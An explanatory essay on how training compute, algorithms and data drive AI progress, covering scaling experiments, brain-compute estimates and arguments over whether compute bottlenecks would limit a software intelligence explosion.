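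The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the team measured only 7.9-fold when it made all the changes together. Adding published estimates for expert blocks, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

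They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can compare tokens directly. Above a floor of 1.9, their errors followed these curves, where C is training compute:

Transformer: 86.2 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

LSTM: 39.7 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same error at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26, which Epoch AI uses.) If a Transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times its own previous compute to keep up, so each tenfold increase multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

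A Transformer without the post-2017 components that the team tested had nearly the same scaling slope as a modern one. Those components therefore seem to reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale, at least within the small range tested.

The second innovation whose benefit grows with scale is Hoffmann's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's earlier recipe put too much of any added compute into parameters, and at large scales the waste grows as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of Hoffmann's recipe from published formulas instead of measuring it.

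They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, and attributed a 352-fold gain to the Transformer, 3.7-fold to Hoffmann's recipe and 2.6-fold to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Hoffmann's recipe, whose gains grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

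On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on compute. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In the team's extrapolation, Transformers with expert blocks improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows. Relative to Transformers without expert blocks, their advantage stays at twofold, so the rate of progress is zero.

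### Why the extrapolation is fragile

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. The 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the measurements, so a slightly different slope would change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

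The experiments also may not have used the best settings for large LSTMs, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning Transformers. The calculation for Hoffmann's recipe assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's, which is unclear for many models.

The broad conclusion is better supported than the total. The Transformer's advantage grew within the range the team measured, and the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain across the variations the team tried. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the team may have understated the role of scale. The team treated expert blocks as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found that the gain increases with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

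The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or anything else developed after 2023, and they did not test the effect of better data. They measured next-token error on a fixed collection of web text. Training on better mathematics problems, for example, might reduce that error only slightly even if it greatly raised scores on a mathematics test.

### The case for better data

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the gain credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mainly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth. Llama 2 may do better on questions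 about obscure old forum posts, but models aren't tested on those.

Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of how better data can improve a model without increasing its size. This could help explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer.

Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers. This spending does not show how much the data helped, and Millidge bases the argument mainly on experience in the field. The essay proposes testing it directly by training old and new designs on old and new data, all with the same compute.

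In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times. Using the newest of both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. This was well short of the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

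This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models on these tests, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a much larger, messier collection. Many recipe improvements also keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot show. The test left out the experts' answers and the synthetic data that Millidge emphasises, so the total contribution of data could be larger or smaller than the results indicate.

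The two explanations are compatible. The Transformer can account for much of the improvement in next-token error since 2012, while better data accounts for much of the more recent improvement in test scores. Better data might also steepen the scaling curve, in which case its benefits would depend on compute too. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are important but is not sure they add up to the measured rate.

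### What would happen if training compute stopped growing

If software progress depends only on time, it would continue at the same pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate is that software alone raises capability by 0.30 units a year, while the best models have been improving by 0.55. The ECI would then keep rising at a little over half its recent rate, or 7 to 8 points a year.

If most gains depend on scale, the slowdown would be sharper. Existing innovations would stop yielding larger gains each year, and developers would have to find new ones that worked at the compute they already had. Forethought used figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare two efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025: 21,400-fold with growing compute, and 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.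 Progress in the later years would have been slower still, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

A freeze could also make innovations harder to discover, because a method whose advantage appears only in large models may look useless in a small experiment. A legal limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back capabilities for longer than a steady threefold rate implies. But Forethought notes that the past is a poor guide in both directions, since methods that become useful only at today's scale or larger might turn out to be more plentiful than earlier ones.

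If progress comes mainly from data, it could continue as long as developers can get better data. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. After that, they would depend on synthetic data, paid experts and new tasks for reinforcement learning. Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. Millidge also sees the need for so much of this data and training as a sign that current models lack a key ability to learn.

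The years after GPT-4 are the closest thing to a test of whether better algorithms and data can replace compute, since capabilities kept improving while the training compute of most leading models grew little. That is hard to explain if gains come mainly from larger training runs, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains it more easily. But developers were using far more compute for other purposes over the same years, so this doesn't show that progress would survive a freeze on all compute.

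## How little compute a general intelligence might need

The compute needed for a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, and the human brain suggests that it could fall much further. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts and learns languages, mathematics and trades. If it does this with far less computation than a frontier training run, then today's runs are so large because of the methods developers use, and general intelligence itself may need much less compute.

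### Carlsmith's estimate

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so their speed has to be converted into FLOP/s. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the number.

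The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling. A simplified version starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If a signal crosses each synapse 0.1 to 1 times per second, and reproducing its effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith finds plausible.

The functional method starts with the compute needed to imitate a part of the brain that artificial systems can already roughly match, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

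The limit method uses energy to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle in physics gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP's worth of brain activity erases at least one bit, the brain cannot exceed that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith only briefly discusses the fourth method, which is based on how much information the brain moves around.

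Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The estimate has not become much firmer since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from the literature. Much of the spread depends on whether an estimate counts only the signals between neurons or also the processing inside their branches and the brain's slower chemistry.

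The central figure roughly equals the top speed of one H100. But a brain-sized network would not fit on one chip, because at one byte per synapse, its 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so it doesn't show that any particular computer could match the brain.

### The cost of a human upbringing

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain therefore does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. That much arithmetic would cost about $1.6 million at the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier for Kimi K2.

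Developers have gone well past this amount:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Human upbringings, at 10²⁴ FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 1,000 |

The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. The Astra figure comes from the *New York Times*, as relayed in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026), and falls between the three-month and six-month estimates given earlier.

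Not all of the best models need runs that large. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is under 100 upbringings. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

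The ratios are very uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies that an upbringing takes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so Astra's training could equal anywhere from ten to 100,000 upbringings. The gap may also depend on counting arithmetic rather than memory traffic. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes to and from memory in 30 years, and that AI chips perform 100 to 1,000 operations for every byte they move. At that rate, Astra's training moved 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ bytes, about as many as a human upbringing.

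People also learn from far less text than language models do. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) puts a person's total at about 200 million tokens. Kimi K2 was trained on nearly 80,000 times as many, but its training used only about 1/25,000 as much computation per token as a brain does, if all the brain's computation is divided among the person's 200 million tokens. The comparison is crude because people also learn by seeing and acting, but it suggests that brains need less data partly because they use more computation on each piece.

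Copying that trade-off with current methods might therefore require more compute. Vegesna and colleagues propose training much larger networks on repeated data. For a collection of 5 trillion tokens, they extrapolate that the best use of 10²⁹ FLOP, 100 times Astra's training compute, would be a set of networks with about 7,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's recipe recommends.

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is only loosely a possible lower bound. The brain is a working example of general intelligence on that low budget, but a better method might need less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one reason to think so. If the scaling laws for AI also applied to brains, the most compute-efficient way to train a brain-sized network would use about 10,000 times as much data as a person sees. A smaller network trained on more data than a person sees might then match a person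 with less compute.

The lifetime figure covers one upbringing, which produces a person with expertise in perhaps one or two fields, whereas general AI, as defined earlier, can do skilled work in nearly all of them. If the first 20 years of learning are common to everyone and each of 1,000 occupations takes another ten, learning them all would take about 10,000 years, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the size of the largest recent training runs. The lifetime figure fits better with the stricter definition, a system that can learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person.

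### Evolution and Cotra's anchors

Evolution refined the design of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. The lifetime sum leaves out the compute needed to find that design, and there is no agreed way to include it.

In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made several guesses at how much compute general AI needs, called "biological anchors". Cotra also estimated how quickly effective compute would grow and when it would reach each anchor. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how the forecast turned out.

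The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Other anchors were based on a network with roughly the brain's computing power but trained by current methods, so the compute required depended on how long each practice task had to be. If the network needs the same number of tasks either way, year-long tasks require about 30 million times as much compute as one-second tasks. The highest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Alexander puts it at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, though other accounts of Cotra's report give about 10⁴¹.

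The estimate therefore varies by at least 17 orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. The largest training runs have already used nearly 1,000 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years and 10⁴⁵ in about 26, not counting any gains from software.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and arrived at a median date in the early 2050s, which in 2022 she moved to about 2040. Alexander thinks the original date was about 20 years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated software progress. The forecast used a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed progress towards general AI would be slower, at about 30% a year. Later estimates for language models were closer to threefold a year.

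Alexander compares a forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year with actual growth of 10.7-fold. Over ten years, the forecast rate multiplies effective compute by about 400,000 and the actual rate by about 20 billion. Using the actual rate in a later version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives a date of about 2030 for general AI.

Alexander sees this as a partial vindication because correcting the growth rates was enough to make the forecast match current expectations. Alexander also says that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days would barely have changed the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging guesses helps only if each has some connection to the truth. More than 90% of the evolution anchor is computation by nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had little to do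 with how human intelligence evolved.

The reply is right that agreement between the extremes and the middle is not evidence for either. A corrected date of 2030 also doesn't test the anchors, because it matches what people now expect, not something that has happened. Experience does count against the lifetime anchor, at least for current methods, because GPT-4 was trained with about 20 lifetimes' worth of compute and was not a general AI.

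### Byrnes's case for a cheap method

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that today's methods need enormous amounts of compute but expects a different method to replace them. He doubts that language models will ever be able to build a billion-dollar company from scratch without human help, however much developers scale them up. Since people can do this, he argues, some learning algorithm must make it possible.

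Byrnes thinks this algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and in Byrnes's view it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. The design also has to fit in the genome, whose roughly 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes. That is less than a thousandth of the space Kimi K2's parameters would take up at one byte each. Evolution could therefore have passed on a very good way of learning, but it cannot have passed on anything like a trained language model.

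On this view, existing scaling laws are a poor guide to what general AI will need. The Transformer and the older LSTM follow different curves, and a new kind of algorithm could follow a third. Byrnes guesses that training a system with human-level ability would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the reference, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $30,000 of rented H100 time. A brain that used this much compute over 30 years would run at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

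Byrnes expects that a single gaming chip would be enough to train a general AI, though it might take many months, and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system. Access to chips would no longer determine who could build general AI, and monitoring large data centres would do little to control it. Chips might still be expensive, because if one could do a skilled person's work, companies would have good reason to buy as many as they could.

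### Replies to Byrnes

Critics have mostly disputed that a simple algorithm would lead to a sudden breakthrough that needs little compute. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet researchers took many years to develop it. The first working version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient. Developers would run it on huge clusters, and perhaps combine it with language models, well before anyone could train it on a gaming chip.

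The same reply uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, to estimate how quickly such a system might improve. Going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player would take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much compute. If general AI improved similarly, owners of large clusters would have a large advantage during that period. Byrnes instead expects researchers to get from an unimpressive prototype to a system that outperforms people at nearly everything in at most about two years, and perhaps almost no time.

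Past progress partly supports the critics. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* notes that several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, and concludes that most gains come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with compute. But these designs all learn in much the same way, by adjusting parameters to reduce prediction error, so their shared limits may not apply to a method that learns differently.

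The payoff from finding the method isn't evidence that we're close to finding it. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm, if it has one. Byrnes answers that hard problems can have simple solutions, citing the Riemann hypothesis as a famous problem that had gone unsolved despite a large reward. It was solved in November 2026 with the help of AI, which weakens Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming software, and would not find the new method themselves.

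Falling compute prices make the search for the new method easier. One commenter estimated a human lifetime of computation at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Researchers can now afford many experiments on that scale. The commenter thought cheaper compute and rising investment in AI research should not, on their own, raise the chance of general AI within ten years above about 25%. Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away but says nobody knows.

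Finding a general intelligence that needs very little compute might still take a lot of it. Researchers would have to test many designs that fail, and some promising designs might work only at large scale. If language models did much of the search, it would also require large data centres, which the finished system could then make unnecessary.

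## Whether AI research itself runs short of compute

AI systems already do part of the research that makes AI better, and they may eventually do all of it. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would improve the software again. If each round came faster than the last without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

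The main objection is that researchers usually can't tell which ideas work just by thinking about them. They have to run experiments, which need compute. A developer with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might have plenty of ideas but a very long wait to test them. The easy ideas also run out, so each further gain tends to take more experiments than the one before.

### A formula for research effort

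Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In AI research, the inputs are experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, which can come from people or AI systems:

R = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

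Suppose K, L and R all start at 1, the inputs have equal weight, and labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000^0.5)², or about 266. If σ is 1, it rises to 1,000^0.5, or about 32. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), just under 2. In this last case, more labour could never raise it past 2, because the labour term in the denominator can only shrink towards zero while the compute term stays at 0.5.

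| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The value of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI researchers have argued that if AI research were similar, a software intelligence explosion would stall before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson sets out this argument and disputes it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The economic estimates Davidson has heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between about two and 100 times today's pace.

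An explosion also depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress with this equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work. Once AI systems replace human researchers, L rises in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of those systems.

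Growth then accelerates without limit if the right-hand side rises faster than A. When σ is above 1, this requires φ + λ > 1. When σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and the condition is φ > 1. With φ at 0.75, λ at 0.6 and equal weights (γ = 0.5), the left-hand sides of these conditions are 1.35, 1.05 and 0.75, so growth accelerates without limit unless σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu think φ is unlikely to exceed 1, because if it did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

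### Estimates from four developers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The 27 observations cover 2014 to 2024, with fewer years for the younger companies. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. The logarithm of compute per employee should then rise linearly with the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices, with slope σ.

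The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. If compute halves in price relative to wages, a company with that elasticity will use about six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute will triple relative to spending on staff. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a fixed amount of hardware would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

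Whitfill and Wu then tried a different version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant. They estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises too.

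The answers differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as a unit of it became much cheaper relative to wages, so they must have bought much more of it, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If those experiments are the real input, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

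The near-zero estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, compute per employee varies only with the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

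The higher estimate of σ also has problems. It falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling on research effort. That ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting effort if the inputs have equal weight, and 1,000 times the labour would still raise research effort about 16-fold. Whether σ is just above or just below 1 therefore matters a great deal for whether a mathematical explosion is possible, but much less for the first few years of faster progress.

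The data don't settle which version is right. The compute version has better data. But if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not change σ, and doing so changes σ completely.

### Davidson's case that compute would not be a tight limit

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. Factories can take years or decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. They could certainly rewrite code and redesign experiments quickly, but they would still have to wait for a training run that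 already used all the available chips.

The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. Better researchers can get more from the same chips by choosing more useful experiments and stopping bad ones early. This is a reason to expect more from AI systems doing research than their numbers alone suggest, though the survey gives only guesses about differences between people.

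A more important argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the condition for an explosion would then be φ + λ > 1, even if labour and compute were poor substitutes.

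A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Developers generally use efficiency gains to train better models, not to shrink their largest runs, so they can't run more experiments near that size. Davidson answers that researchers might learn enough from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the developer's compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years. Fewer experiments near that size were therefore possible, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

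That history is less reassuring than it seems, because developers also hired many more researchers over the same years, and larger training runs made some innovations more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. Fixed hardware would remove the gains that come from larger runs. Still, the history is evidence against the extreme version of the objection, that extra researchers are useless without more near-frontier experiments.

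Davidson also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. At a σ of about 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only five- or sixfold. He thinks they could do much better by running smaller experiments, improving every part of the software and finding entirely new methods. He sees no good equivalent to these options in a washing-machine factory. His preferred range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a lower ceiling.

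Finally, he argues that to improve AI, researchers need only one route that uses little experiment compute, such as improving the tools around existing models or using models to produce better training data. However, gains from a single route can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. They also consider a system that needs two processes of equal cost, where making one free only halves the total cost.

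Overall, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and to become a serious limit later. But the effect could be noticeable fairly early. If ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83), a 1,000-fold rise in labour produces about a third of the research effort it would if σ were 1.

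### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts its estimates with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. It holds compute fixed and sets σ at 1.

In Forethought's formula, thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8-fold, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The two effects together make progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys and interviews ranged from 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median of eight and a range of two to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

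After this first jump, progress could speed up or slow down. Forethought uses r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

Forethought began with an r of 1.4, based on image recognition, and raised it to about 4 to include better capabilities and post-training. It then more than halved r, to 1.7, because neither experiment compute nor the scale of the hardware would be growing, and lowered it to 1.2 because returns would worsen over time. With the other parameters at their median values, software would first double in about 11 days, and the next doubling would take about 3% less time. A somewhat lower r would turn this slight acceleration into a slowdown.

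The model also needs a limit on how good software can get. Forethought guessed that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as a human upbringing, so matching the efficiency of human learning would give a 10,000-fold gain (plausibly 100-fold to a million-fold). It guessed that better data and learning algorithms could add a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, but acknowledged that this was one of the least certain parts of the model.

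Forethought ran the model many times with different values and got these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought assumes that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress means a 1,000-fold rise. Because only about half of recent progress came from software, achieving that rise with software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

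These figures can't be used to answer the objection about experiments, because Forethought assumed a value of σ that puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. If σ were 0.7 and the inputs had equal weight, progress could speed up at most about fivefold, so even the median first jump, which is eightfold, would be impossible. But the estimates also assume fixed compute, which makes them more cautious, since developers would probably keep adding chips.

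### What past innovations needed

Another way to judge the objection is by how much compute researchers used to discover today's methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

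The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 32 hours, for $64, at the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier for Kimi K2. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any arithmetic to test. Some of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check whether the answer changed without training a whole model. These tests could still need a lot of hardware, and the test of one method for splitting training across many chips used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

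Barnett then estimated that capping each innovation's experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half the list, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This supports Davidson's view that small experiments can lead to important discoveries, as does the trend in compute use. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models grew fivefold a year. The first tests of new ideas have therefore been getting smaller relative to frontier training runs.

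But the list includes only successes. The compute figure for the Transformer paper excludes every rival idea that failed, and developers have to spend compute testing those too. Barnett also counted only the first published tests, not later work to check that an innovation held up in larger models. He left out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. The list also gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, so blocking half the innovations could prevent much more or much less than half the progress.

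The growth in the compute needed to test an innovation would also matter more if the supply of hardware stopped growing. At 2.5-fold a year, a test would take about 100 times as much compute after five years. Barnett projects that the median test would use about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, roughly a third of Kimi K2's pre-training. Some of that growth may come from researchers using more compute because they have it, and a shortage would push them to use less.

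### Agents inside OpenAI

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, now do enough research to give some direct evidence on whether AI research runs short of compute. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

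How long agents run does not show how much useful work they do. A November report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents succeeded. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

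In the November figures, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At $2 an hour each, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s for a day, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

Agents therefore compete with experiments for chips. The earlier example, in which labour rises 1,000-fold and experiment compute doesn't change, works only if agents become much more efficient or the developer has other chips to run them on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without more chips, growth like that would eventually leave less compute for experiments.

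OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired more compute, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

A change in security rules that month gives a better indication of how scarce chips were. OpenAI began requiring researchers to run its Astra model in more secure systems, and over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other work waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute were limiting their research, but the figures don't measure how valuable that work was.

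The need for human labour also still limits research at OpenAI. Over six months, someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Labour is still scarce in some parts of the work and the hardware is growing, so OpenAI is not yet an example of abundant research labour with fixed hardware.

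### Is progress already sustaining itself?

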